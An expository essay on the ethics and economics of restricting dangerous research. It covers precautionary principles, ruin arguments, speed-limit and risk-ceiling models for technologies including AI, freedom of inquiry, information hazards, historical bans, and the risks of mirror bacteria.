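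The philosopher Max More proposed a rival rule in 2004, the proactionary principle. It values people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. They should judge risks by the available science instead of popular fears, count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, and treat natural dangers no more leniently than technological ones. More argues that precaution stops people from learning by experiment. For example, doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. He also says that excessive caution by American regulators set gene therapy back by years after a patient died in a 1999 trial at the University of Pennsylvania.

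More accepts proportionate restrictions, but only when the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable. That condition is sensible for gene therapy, where one death can teach doctors how to protect the next patient. But it would also rule out restrictions on a technology with a one in a million chance of killing everyone, even though nobody would survive to learn from the accident.

### The least bad worst outcome

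Another way to choose without probabilities is maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is absurd as a rule for every decision. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), therefore limits maximin to special cases. He takes three conditions from John Rawls and adds a fourth:

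1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Harsanyi's example fails the first two conditions, because we know how rarely planes crash and the job matters a great deal.

Suppose that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth, and nobody can say how likely this is. Forgoing the experiment would mean giving up some knowledge of particles, which most people could live without. Gardiner's rule requires forgoing it if the danger is realistic. Physicists who think the danger is unrealistic can accept the rule and still run the experiment.

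Maximin doesn't help us decide whether to halt all technology. Continuing could end in extinction, but so could stopping, because a halted civilisation would still face asteroids and its existing weapons. The worst outcomes are equally bad, so the rule favours neither option. The second condition fails too, since stopping doesn't guarantee survival. We could break the tie by choosing whichever option is less likely to end in extinction, but under the first condition we have no reliable probabilities. A rough comparison might still be possible, since someone who can't put a number on either danger could reasonably believe that going ten years without a particular experiment is safer than running it.

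Most disputed research falls between these two cases. A virologist might say that without her experiment there will be no vaccine, and without the vaccine a pandemic will kill everyone. If we count such a long chain as realistic, nearly every option has extinction as its worst outcome, so maximin can rarely help us choose. If we dismiss it, we should also dismiss equally long chains that lead from the experiment to catastrophe. So Gardiner's fourth condition requires at least a rough judgment of probability, even though maximin is meant for people who don't have reliable probabilities.

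### Small chances of ruin

Repetition makes small risks large. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare humanity to a gambler who can't return to the table after losing everything. If each gamble has a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* gambles is 1 − 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>:

- after 100 gambles, 1 per cent;
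- after 1,000, about 10 per cent;
- after 10,000, 63 per cent;
- after 50,000, more than 99 per cent.

Someone who accepts one gamble because the risk is small has the same reason to accept the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

That goes too far, because a single gamble with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin adds only that much risk. Nor is ruin certain if the gambles become safer quickly enough, just as a civilisation can survive if its hazard rate keeps falling. But the argument shows that regulators shouldn't judge each experiment in isolation. A government that wanted to keep the total risk below 1 per cent could only ever approve about 100 such experiments.

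Taleb and colleagues apply their rule only to harm that can spread across the world. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough for a small number of nuclear power stations, because accidents there can be terrible but stay local. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. Their test is useful because we can often tell whether harm can spread without knowing any probabilities. It separates a contagious new virus, for example, from a toxic chemical that stays where it spills.

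But the fact that harm can spread doesn't show that it would be ruinous. Taleb and colleagues trust traditional crops more than engineered ones because evolution has had a long time to eliminate dangerous variations. Conjectures and Refutations replies that evolution has no tendency to prevent disasters. The Black Death killed between 30 and 60 per cent of Europeans. Learning to manipulate genes might help stop the next plague.

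The hardest problem for the ruin argument is that it works only if there is a safe alternative. Taleb and colleagues say that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite, and any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But if refusing a technology also carries some chance of ruin, both options have infinite expected harm, and we must still compare the probabilities of ruin.

Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids and controlling volcanoes would remove every natural threat to humanity, but switching it on carried a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. The natural risk of extinction is probably less than one in 870,000 a year, so the system would have to run for at least 87 years to prevent as much risk as it created. People who refused to take any chance of ruin could never switch it on. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this problem by treating some natural risks as practically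 zero, because life has survived for three billion years. But life has survived even though most species that ever lived are extinct, so its survival doesn't show that the natural risk to our species is practically zero.

### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued for caution on moral grounds. He said that when predictions about a technology conflict, people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of great benefit, because they can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He added that evolution can survive many errors because its steps are small, while technology takes large steps that leave little time to correct mistakes. Jonas also thought that nobody has the right to gamble with everything other people have, including the existence of future generations.

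There are several objections:

- Both sides can prophesy doom. Deutsch predicts that a society that stops learning will eventually die, and Jonas's rule doesn't say which disaster to fear more.
- It rewards exaggeration. If the most frightening prediction gets the most attention, people who want attention will make frightening predictions.
- Jonas allowed people to risk everything to prevent the greatest evil, though not to make life better. Someone who believes that only superintelligent machines can save humanity from itself could use this exception to justify building them.

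Jonas answered the complaint about false alarms by saying that people issue warnings to prevent what they predict, so it would be unfair to mock the alarmists afterwards. This is true of warnings that people acted on. But if we never count a failed prediction against the person who made it, we can't learn whose warnings to trust.

His rule is most convincing when the same experiment could lead to catastrophe or enormous benefits, the evidence for each outcome is about equally good, and not running the experiment is fairly safe. In that case, the promised benefits shouldn't outweigh the danger merely because they are exciting.

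### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

These rules mostly treat the decision as final, but people can often wait and decide later. Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, using it brings a benefit of 10 a year for ten years. If it is dangerous, using it causes an irreversible loss of 500. Using it at once has an expected value of 90 − 50 = 40, which is better than the zero from a permanent ban. Whether it is also better than waiting depends on how people learn about the danger.

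| First year | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Use it fully | 40 |
| Wait, and find out whether it is dangerous | 81 |
| Wait, and find out nothing | 31 |
| Use a tenth as much and find out, with a tenth of the harm if it is dangerous | 77 |
| Use a tenth as much and find out, with all the harm if it is dangerous | 32 |

Waiting is best if the danger will become clear without anyone using the technology, perhaps because other scientists are studying it. If people can learn only by using the technology, waiting is the worst choice in the table and a small trial is much better. But a small trial helps only if it limits the harm. A city can limit the harm from driverless buses by trying ten before buying a thousand, but a small trial with a dangerous virus may not limit the harm, because one escaped virus can cause the same pandemic as a hundred.

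In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a technology, such as generative AI, that makes industries more productive but may turn out to be dangerous. Industries that have adopted it may be unable to give it up. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that it is safe. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later.

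They also find that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly when the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity. Faster growth then puts more of the potential gains and losses in the future, when people will know more, so it is worth giving up some benefits now to avoid committing too early. A company's claim that its product is improving too quickly to regulate may therefore be a reason for regulators to slow its adoption.

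### Why a speed limit works

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. In its model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and a firm decides how far to scale it up in each period but can't scale it back down. Everyone learns more as the scale increases and as time passes, but the firm may know things that the regulator doesn't. Some side effects may appear only after the technology has been in wide use for a long time, so neither a quick trial nor waiting alone would reveal them.

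The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants, but does know that the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. For example, suppose the next step would benefit both the firm and society by 10 if the technology is good. If it is bad, society would lose 100 and the firm only 20. Society should hold back if the chance that the technology is bad is above 9 per cent, but the firm will hold back only if that chance is above 33 per cent.

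Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology itself, using public information, and forbids the firm to go faster. The limit changes as new evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy in their model does better in the worst case. The proof is long, but the idea is fairly simple:

1. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. No policy can then do better than the regulator's own best plan, so no policy can guarantee more than that.
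2. If the firm goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the result of that plan.
3. If the firm goes more slowly, it has a reason to fear that the technology is bad or to wait for more information. Society has more to lose than the firm does, so going slowly is at least as good for society.

The speed limit therefore guarantees as much as any policy could. A tax might do better if the regulator knew exactly how the firm would respond, but worse if the regulator guessed wrong. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, when there are finitely many possible levels of technology, only the speed limit, of the policies with this guarantee, would never give the regulator a reason to abandon it partway through. This matters because firms may ignore a rule they expect the government to drop.

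The result depends on the firm being too eager. A drug company might be too cautious about a new vaccine because patients could sue it for injuries, while most of the benefit would go to people who never paid for a dose. A speed limit wouldn't correct that caution. The result also depends on the regulator being able to see how far the firm has scaled up and stop it from going further.

If even the smallest step looks too dangerous, the regulator can set the speed limit at zero, which is a ban, and raise it when the evidence improves. If waiting will never produce evidence and the first step could destroy civilisation, the limit may stay at zero for ever. An all-or-nothing experiment is harder to regulate than a technology that people can introduce gradually, because it has no small version to learn from.

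### A ceiling and a deadline

Sunstein objected that precaution against one danger creates another. Gan examines a case of this in AI, where a regulator wants to promise both that development will never be too dangerous and that it will not take too long. The first promise is a risk ceiling, which caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe at about 5 per cent. The second is a development deadline, under which no stage may arrive more than a year late, because a rival might catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces the hazard.

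In Gan's scenario, development would take 18 months at full speed, so the deadline allows 30:

1. Without any safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it nearly six times.
2. If they used all the developer's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. That fits within 30 months.
3. If safety research were only half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

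Nobody can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. The real threshold is higher, because this figure is calculated for a developer that spends everything on safety, and such a developer would never finish the system.

Gan's plan of doing safety research first, in this case for a year, would keep both promises if that research were at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. Computing power quadruples in that year, so work that would have used half of the developer's computers at the start needs only an eighth by the end, and the rest can go to safety. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of the developer's services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. If the research were between 57 and 69 per cent as productive as assumed, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

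Doing the safety research first is not always best. If its productivity tripled while the systems improved, and half of the early findings no longer applied by the end, the pause that reduced total risk the most would start in the tenth month. But a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

A ceiling of about 5 per cent a month would also permit a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe over 30 months if the hazard stayed at the maximum, because the risk accumulates, as it does for Taleb's gambler. The plan with a year of safety research is much safer because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator could instead limit the total risk over the whole period, but would still need to know how productive safety research is. If the research turned out to be too unproductive, the regulator would have to accept more danger or let the rival catch up.

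## Does freedom of inquiry rule out limits?

Unlike a speed limit on a technology, which restricts what a firm may sell, a ban on an experiment restricts what people may find out. Many scientists and philosophers think no government should have that power. They argue that knowledge is good in itself, that censors make mistakes, that science works best when scientists run it, and that knowledge harms nobody until somebody misuses it. Most of them had heretics, dissidents or weapons in mind, and not all of their arguments apply to an experiment that could kill everyone by accident.

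### Knowledge for its own sake

Marie Curie told an audience at Vassar College that scientific work "must be done for itself, for the beauty of science". Thomas Douglas quotes this as a defence of research with no obvious use. When Curie discovered radium, nobody knew that hospitals would want it. Radium helped doctors treat cancer, but it also poisoned women who painted it on watch dials, and radiation probably caused the illness that killed Curie.

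The physician Lewis Thomas told an audience in Houston that he knew of no scientific discovery people had cause to regret, "not even the atom bomb", according to an essay in VQR, an American literary quarterly. The essay calls this an act of faith because the claim assumes that all knowledge has good consequences in the end.

Knowledge can be good in itself without outweighing everything else. Douglas points out that if knowledge always came first, governments should pay for hospitals and schools only as far as these helped science. Even someone who cared about nothing but knowledge would have a reason to refuse some experiments. Suppose an experiment would add one ten-millionth to what people know but have a one in a million chance of killing everyone. On average, it would destroy ten times as much knowledge as it created, not counting what people would have discovered later.

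### Mill's argument from fallibility

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill defended free speech on the ground that anybody can be wrong. Eigi (2012), in *Two Millian Arguments*, summarises his reasons:

- The popular opinion may be false, and people need to hear the alternatives to find this out.
- If it is true, people who never have to defend it will come to hold it as a dogma.
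- Most opinions contain only part of the truth, and other opinions may supply the rest.

This is a strong argument against forbidding a theory or a question, because the censor may be mistaken. But Mill was writing about opinions, and an experiment is an act. He thought newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A physicist who publishes a theory about a dangerous form of matter is like the newspaper. A physicist who tries to make that matter goes further than the person addressing the mob, who has only spoken.

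Mill was optimistic because people can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience". Nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone, so when research carries that risk, human fallibility is a reason for caution. Mill's argument still supports protecting people who criticise either the researchers or the officials who want to stop them.

### Who should run science?

Some defenders of scientific autonomy argue that outside control makes science less productive. According to *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022), they worry that regulators may push researchers away from the most promising work, that scientists who can't read one another's results will repeat experiments, and that even an unused power to censor may frighten people away from whole subjects.

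These are good reasons to let biologists decide which proteins to study, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much danger everyone else should face. Evans and colleagues imagine a laboratory that discovers an easy way to make a germ as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. Anyone who insists that the researchers alone should decide whether to publish would have to believe that their autonomy outweighs any number of deaths.

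Scientists also have career interests, and they may not know what security agencies know. In 2005, an American advisory board approved a paper on rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus. The editor of the journal *Science* said he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

### Is knowledge neutral?

The Nobel laureate physiologist Roger Guillemin once objected when *Time* magazine put a story about cruise missiles in its science section. Missiles were technology, he said, and the use and misuse of knowledge was "the realm of politicians, engineers and technologists". On this view, knowledge is neither good nor bad, and only the people who apply it can do wrong.

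An essayist in VQR replies that science and technology depend on each other too closely for scientists to deny responsibility for the disasters. In *The Scientist, Qua Scientist, Is an Ethical Agent* (2024), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that ethical values are part of a scientist's job.

Even if knowledge is neutral, that doesn't justify a dangerous experiment. The fact that a virus can spread through the air may be neutral, but a scientist who infects ferrets to find out has to handle the virus, which could escape. The experiment itself would then have caused the harm, without any politician or engineer misusing the results.

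### Sinsheimer's case for restraint

In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry* (1976), the biologist Robert Sinsheimer challenged freedom of inquiry, though he wrote that for a scientist to do so was "akin to heresy". He distinguished limits on the means of research from limits on its ends. Limits on means, such as a ban on experiments that expose the public to serious hazards, were easier to accept. Gene splicing, which was new, worried him because escaped organisms, unlike fallout or DDT, can reproduce, so nobody could undo a leak.

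He was less sure about the ends. He wrote that perhaps people are not wise enough to know what they do not want to know. But he listed four kinds of research that he thought would do more harm than good: attempts to contact extraterrestrials, cheaper ways of separating isotopes, a simple method of choosing a child's sex, and indiscriminate research on ageing. He returned to the subject in *The Presumptions of Science* (1978).

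Fifty years later, Sinsheimer's record is mixed. Gene splicing has caused no known catastrophe, and it gave diabetics a reliable supply of human insulin. His worry about isotopes has held up better, and Bostrom shares it. Choosing the sex of children unbalanced some populations. In the 2000s, nearly 120 boys were born in China for every 100 girls. But parents there mostly relied on ultrasound scans and abortion, so a ban on the research Sinsheimer had in mind would not have prevented the imbalance.

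His case for limits is stronger when the research methods are dangerous than when the answers may be unwelcome, because it is easier to foresee that a living organism might escape than what a society will do with a discovery. He wanted restraint to mean "guidance and pacing, not eternal prohibition". He thought people should get better at predicting the effects of their interventions in nature before those interventions became too large.

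### Freedom bounded by harm

Kitcher argues for a limit based on the value of freedom itself. As Eigi explains, Kitcher thinks Mill defended free speech because people need it to live in their own way. Some research, such as work on inborn differences between races or sexes, can make it harder for people who are already disadvantaged to live that way. The public may believe results that fit old prejudices more readily than the evidence justifies, and refuting them later does not repair the damage. Kitcher concludes that scientists should sometimes leave such questions alone. According to *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement*, he thinks this duty holds whatever the research is likely to find.

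Kitcher opposes a legal ban because people would see it as an attempt to hide the truth. Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argue that even a voluntary limit would backfire, because conscientious scientists would leave the field to prejudiced ones. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* (2022) finds some of Kitcher's key premises unconvincing. Eigi prefers the philosopher Helen Longino's remedy, in which scientists from varied backgrounds criticise one another's hidden assumptions. Biased work would then fail as science, without anyone having to forbid it.

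Criticism can limit the damage from a biased study, because the harm depends on people believing it, but criticism can't contain a virus that has escaped. Although Kitcher wrote about prejudice, his reasoning supports limits on experiments that could be catastrophic more easily than it supports the limits he proposed. The case for limiting these experiments doesn't require a theory of how the public will interpret the results, because people killed in an accident lose the freedom to live in their own way.

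The old idea of forbidden knowledge assumes a judge who knows everything, as God does in the story of Eden. The philosopher Deborah Johnson has revised it for human judges, who have only partial knowledge and whose choices about what to study reflect somebody's interests and values. She therefore thinks arguing over what to forbid distracts people from who chooses the direction of research, and how. This makes many limits look less dramatic, because funders already turn down a great deal of research and nobody calls it forbidden. But if a rich enthusiast wants to fund a dangerous experiment privately, somebody still has to decide whether to stop it.

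### May scientists leave the consequences to others?

Scientists still have to decide whether to pursue research that the law allows. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said that scientists who find a "technically sweet" idea pursue it first and leave the arguments about its use until later. Douglas calls this attitude scientific isolationism, the view that people can make decisions about science without judging how others are likely to use the results. We don't accept this attitude from other suppliers. For example, a company that sells a cleaning chemical should care if its customers are using it to make illegal drugs.

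Douglas argues that scientists have to think about how people might use their work even if they can't predict it, just as a government deciding whether to sell arms to rebels in a civil war has to think about the consequences despite similar uncertainty. Scientists also can't always assume that somebody else would do the work if they didn't. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments on making bird flu more transmissible, and the pause lasted about a year.

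A better defence is that society divides moral work between people. A lawyer argues for her client and relies on the court to reach a just verdict. In the same way, scientists could pursue the truth while regulators watched for danger, which would save effort and leave the judgment to specialists. Douglas objects that this works only if regulators do watch for danger, and research ethics committees usually check how scientists treat volunteers without asking what others might do with the results. Douglas also argues that, even with good regulators, a quick check by the scientists would take little effort if they did it only when the danger was clear and severe.

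Dividing the work makes even less sense for accidents, because a virologist is an expert on her own experiment, even if she can reasonably say that she is no expert on terrorism.

### Why bans on content go wrong

Deutsch's point that nobody can predict discoveries also counts against bans on content. Research in the 1960s on how bacteria resist viruses led to the discovery of enzymes that cut DNA at particular places. These enzymes made genetic engineering possible, including both the medicines and the dangers it brought. A committee trying to prevent engineered pandemics in 1960 would hardly have thought of banning this research, and a ban would have prevented the medicines too.

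A committee judging a single experiment only has to predict what could happen while the researchers look for the answer. Before the ferret experiments, researchers were aware that the altered virus might spread through the air, even though they didn't yet know whether it would.

Bans can also cover more than lawmakers intend. After scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, some American state legislators wrote bans that applied to cloning any cell or molecule, which biologists do every day. Others proposed definitions of cloning that seemed to include identical twins. Bad rules can last for decades. In 1958, Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals could do this at high enough doses, but Congress did not relax the rule for pesticide residues until 1996.

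The worst bans protect a government's own beliefs. Sinsheimer admits that history "from the Inquisition to Lysenko" suggests people would abuse a power to restrain inquiry. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics, won Stalin's support. The government dismissed or imprisoned many geneticists, leaving hardly anyone to point out the mistake. Genetics flourished in other countries, and a national ban on dangerous work might likewise send it abroad. But a ban on one kind of experiment differs from Lysenko's campaign if scientists remain free to say that the ban is wrong.

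### Restraining the regulators

Evans and colleagues accept that governments should censor some research, but they don't trust regulators to weigh the costs and benefits without further checks. If a regulator allows a study and disaster follows, the public will blame the regulator. If the regulator blocks a study that would have led to a cure, probably nobody will ever know. Regulators therefore have a reason to restrict too much. The proposed safeguards come from the law and philosophy of free speech:

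- **Independence.** The people who decide should not answer to politicians worried about the next election.
- **Strict scrutiny.** American courts let the government restrict speech for its content only if this serves a compelling interest, targets that interest narrowly, and restricts speech as little as possible. Regulators could have to pass the same test before they censor research, and an easier one before they take milder measures.
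- **Agreed dangers.** The philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued that free people could accept a ban on bomb-making instructions, but not a ban on revolutionary politics, because they would be letting the government decide what they should believe. On this test, a government could suppress a recipe for a pandemic virus. It could not suppress inconvenient climate data, as officials at the American Environmental Protection Agency tried to do in 2003.

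A case involving botulinum toxin, the most lethal poison known, shows how narrow a restriction can be. Researchers who found what seemed to be a new form of the toxin, with no known antidote, agreed to keep its genetic sequence secret. They published the sequence in June 2015, after tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked.

The proposal works less well for accidents than for censorship. Regulators may also restrict research too little. The National Institutes of Health funded research on enhanced influenza viruses while coordinating the board that advised on its risks. Regulators can use Scanlon's test to determine which harms count, but not how likely they are, which was what Fouchier and his critics disagreed about.

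In one respect, though, limits meant to prevent accidents should be easier to justify. American courts are more lenient towards rules about the time, place or manner of speech than towards rules about its content. A rule that confines an experiment to one high-security laboratory is of the first kind, because scientists can still ask the question and publish the answer.

### Information hazards

The danger sometimes lies in the answer. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Several of his types matter for research:

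- A data hazard comes from details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ.
- An idea hazard needs no details. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many published facts is the most dangerous.
- A development hazard comes from progress that gives people new powers, including technologies that are likely to cause severe accidents.

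Secrecy can make some of these hazards worse, because an enemy who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having. In the 1980s, the British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, helped make it a bestseller.

A limit on publishing restricts researchers less than a limit on doing the research, but it cannot prevent an accident during the original experiment. An employee can also leak the result or a hacker can steal it, and a rumour that the experiment worked may be enough to guide a rival.

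Secrecy can still prevent accidents in other laboratories. Suppose an experiment has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic for each year a laboratory works on it. One laboratory does it for a year and publishes the method, and ten others then repeat it for five years each. The total risk is about 51 in 10,000, and 50 of those 51 come from the laboratories that read the paper. Withholding the method would remove most of the risk, provided nobody else worked it out. The original laboratory could still share the details with people making a vaccine, which it could not do if it had never run the experiment.

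### Openness and secrecy

Secrecy hides mistakes as well as dangerous methods. Physicists improved the safety case for colliders because critics could read the earlier arguments and find the gaps. Lipsitch and Inglesby could challenge Fouchier's risk estimate because he had published each step. The Soviet cover-up of the Sverdlovsk accident kept laboratories elsewhere from learning from it.

People who control secrets may also overvalue them. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings status and power, so insiders tend to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz thought openness would make a country militarily stronger, at least in peacetime, even if its rivals remained secretive.

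Secret research can be good science. Evans and colleagues note that classified laboratories have been productive and that many scientists there find they have enough freedom. Wartime scientists working in secret were right about whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but the later calculation for Castle Bravo, also secret, was wrong. Few outsiders had the chance to catch that error, though nobody can say whether one would have.

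Bostrom suggests that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry may itself rest on an information hazard. Habits of honest inquiry are fragile, and people who see others making convenient exceptions may start making their own. This is a reason to keep exceptions few and to say publicly that they exist, but it doesn't require a laboratory to publish instructions for making a dangerous virus.

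The case for openness is strongest for safety arguments and accident reports, because criticism of them makes everyone safer. Physicists could publish the whole safety case for a collider without helping anyone to build one. Virologists have a harder problem, because reviewers may need to know exactly which mutations let a strain spread to judge how dangerous it is, and anyone who wanted to make the virus would need the same information. Independent reviewers could read those details in confidence while the laboratory published everything else, but the public would then have to trust the reviewers about the most important part.

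## Can dangerous work be stopped while the rest goes on?

A government can respect free inquiry and still ban a few experiments, as long as the ban doesn't stop related research. John von Neumann, who worked on the hydrogen bomb, thought no such ban could succeed.

### Lions and lambs

Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, argued that technology had outgrown the Earth. Since the eighteenth century, people had coped with the strains of industry by spreading over more land and forming larger states, but now they were running out of room. Even a minor invention in nuclear weapons might decide a war before the other side could respond. He did not think that banning the worst technologies would help, and LawSnap's *Can We Survive Technology* quotes his reasons:

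- The branches of science and technology are so intertwined that suppressing one of them would, in the long run, mean ending all technological progress.
- Useful and harmful techniques are so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs".

His own remedy, quoted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, was a series of "small, correct decisions".

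A ban can stop dangerous work without stopping the science it shares with other work, if it applies near the end, where the products differ. The physics of a nuclear power station is much the same as the physics of a bomb, and nobody could teach one without teaching most of the other. But nearly every country has given up nerve gas, and none of them had to close its chemistry departments.

Von Neumann was also thinking about war. He wrote that the crisis did not come from "accidental events or human errors". A country that gives up a weapon has to worry about an enemy that keeps it, but a laboratory that gives up an experiment because it might kill everyone has less to fear from its rivals, since the experiment would kill them too. A rival who thinks the experiment is safe may still want to do it first.

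### Joy and his critics

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, became alarmed after he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He worried most that the products of these technologies might copy themselves. Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, quotes his conclusion that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous".

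Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would deprive sick people of cures and drive the research underground, where the least responsible people would do it. But he accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as an agreement not to build tiny machines that could copy themselves in the wild. Both men were willing to give up some research, and they disagreed mainly about how much.

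Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, agreed with Joy that self-replication was a serious problem, but complained that most predictions about technology had "tunnel vision" because forecasters look at what a machine could do and forget the people who may regulate it, refuse it or find another use for it. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse.

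Neither has happened, which is a good reason to doubt that every possible technology will spread. But society needs time to resist a technology. Nuclear power spread slowly, so voters and engineers could respond to each accident. They would have no such chance if an organism escaped from the first laboratory to make it and could not be stopped.

### Protection first

Differential technological development requires less than relinquishment does, because people only have to develop protection against a dangerous technology before they develop the technology itself.

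To develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, planners have to predict which will be which. They also have to predict whether their funding will change the order in which the technologies arrive, which it won't if other funders pay for the work they turn down. And they need to know how much protective research will speed up dangerous research, because the two often share methods.

Research that hastens both a dangerous technology and the protection against it can still reduce risk overall. In one model, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year until the dangerous technology arrives, and 0.5 per cent a year from then until the protection ends the danger. Getting the protection a year sooner removes 0.5 percentage points of cumulative risk, while getting the dangerous technology a year sooner adds only 0.4, because the world would have faced the other 0.1 anyway. A research programme that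 brings the protection forward by a year is therefore worthwhile unless it also brings the danger forward by more than 15 months.

In practice, nobody knows these dates, though they are easier to predict when a technology is nearly ready. People may not even agree on whether an experiment helps prevent a catastrophe or makes one more likely. Fouchier regards his work on influenza in ferrets as protection against a pandemic, while Lipsitch and Inglesby regard it as a possible cause of one.

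Michael Nielsen proposes speeding up safety and capability together. This should be easier to agree on than a slowdown, because nobody has to give up a project. It already happens in some industries, such as aviation, where passengers avoid airlines whose planes crash, so manufacturers have a reason to make planes safer as well as faster. But most of the people an escaped virus would kill are not the laboratory's customers, so somebody else would have to pay for their safety. Speeding up safety also doesn't help if no safety measure would be good enough.

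### Bans that held, and one that failed

Governments have had some success with bans. In 1987, they agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined the treaty. Chemical companies resisted at first but became more willing once they had substitutes to sell. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had started rising again. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

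In 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, although a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. They lost very little from the ban, since they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. Biologists have also kept to temporary limits, such as their pause on some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s.

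The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons failed badly. The Soviet Union signed it and then built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Anthrax from this programme killed people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. The treaty provided for no inspectors, and much of the equipment for making weapons also had peaceful uses, so the Soviet government could hide what it was doing.

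The bans on ozone-damaging chemicals, blinding lasers and germ weapons all named something fairly specific and left related work alone. A clear definition is not enough, though, because the Soviet Union broke the germ weapons ban. Its leaders thought the weapons would give them an advantage, and they had good reason to think nobody would catch them. The other two bans held because people could manage without what was banned, and cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves evidence in the air.

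These few cases do not show how often bans succeed. They may also make bans look more effective than they are, because governments find it easiest to ban things that few people want. Knowing this can still help someone choose what to ban.

### Molecules in a mirror

Biologists are now trying to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody has made and which some of them had hoped to make.

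Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, much as a left shoe and a right shoe have the same parts but don't fit the same foot. For reasons nobody knows, life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars.

Our bodies often can't use the mirror-image form of a molecule. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, gives the example of left-handed glucose, which people can taste but can't digest. Somebody patented it decades ago as a calorie-free sweetener, but it cost too much to make and never reached the shops.

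The body is slow to break down mirror molecules, which can also make them good medicines. The drug etelcalcetide, made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes such molecules as "not a focus of concern" because they cannot reproduce.

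A mirror bacterium would be a whole living cell with all its molecules reversed, and it could reproduce. In the MIT Technology Review article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes (2026) describes how the immunologist Timothy Hand came to see the danger. The cells that detect invaders use receptors that have a handedness and may not recognise a mirror bacterium, so the body might never start to fight the infection. Hand initially wasn't worried, because the body can make antibodies against any shape, but he then considered that before that can happen, cells have to detect the invader.

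Outside the body, viruses and small predators limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria, but many of them might be unable to attack a mirror bacterium. Such a bacterium would have less food it could use, so it would probably grow slowly. But a slow-growing population can still become enormous if nothing kills it. A single bacterium that divided once a day, with enough food and no deaths, would have about a trillion descendants after 40 days.

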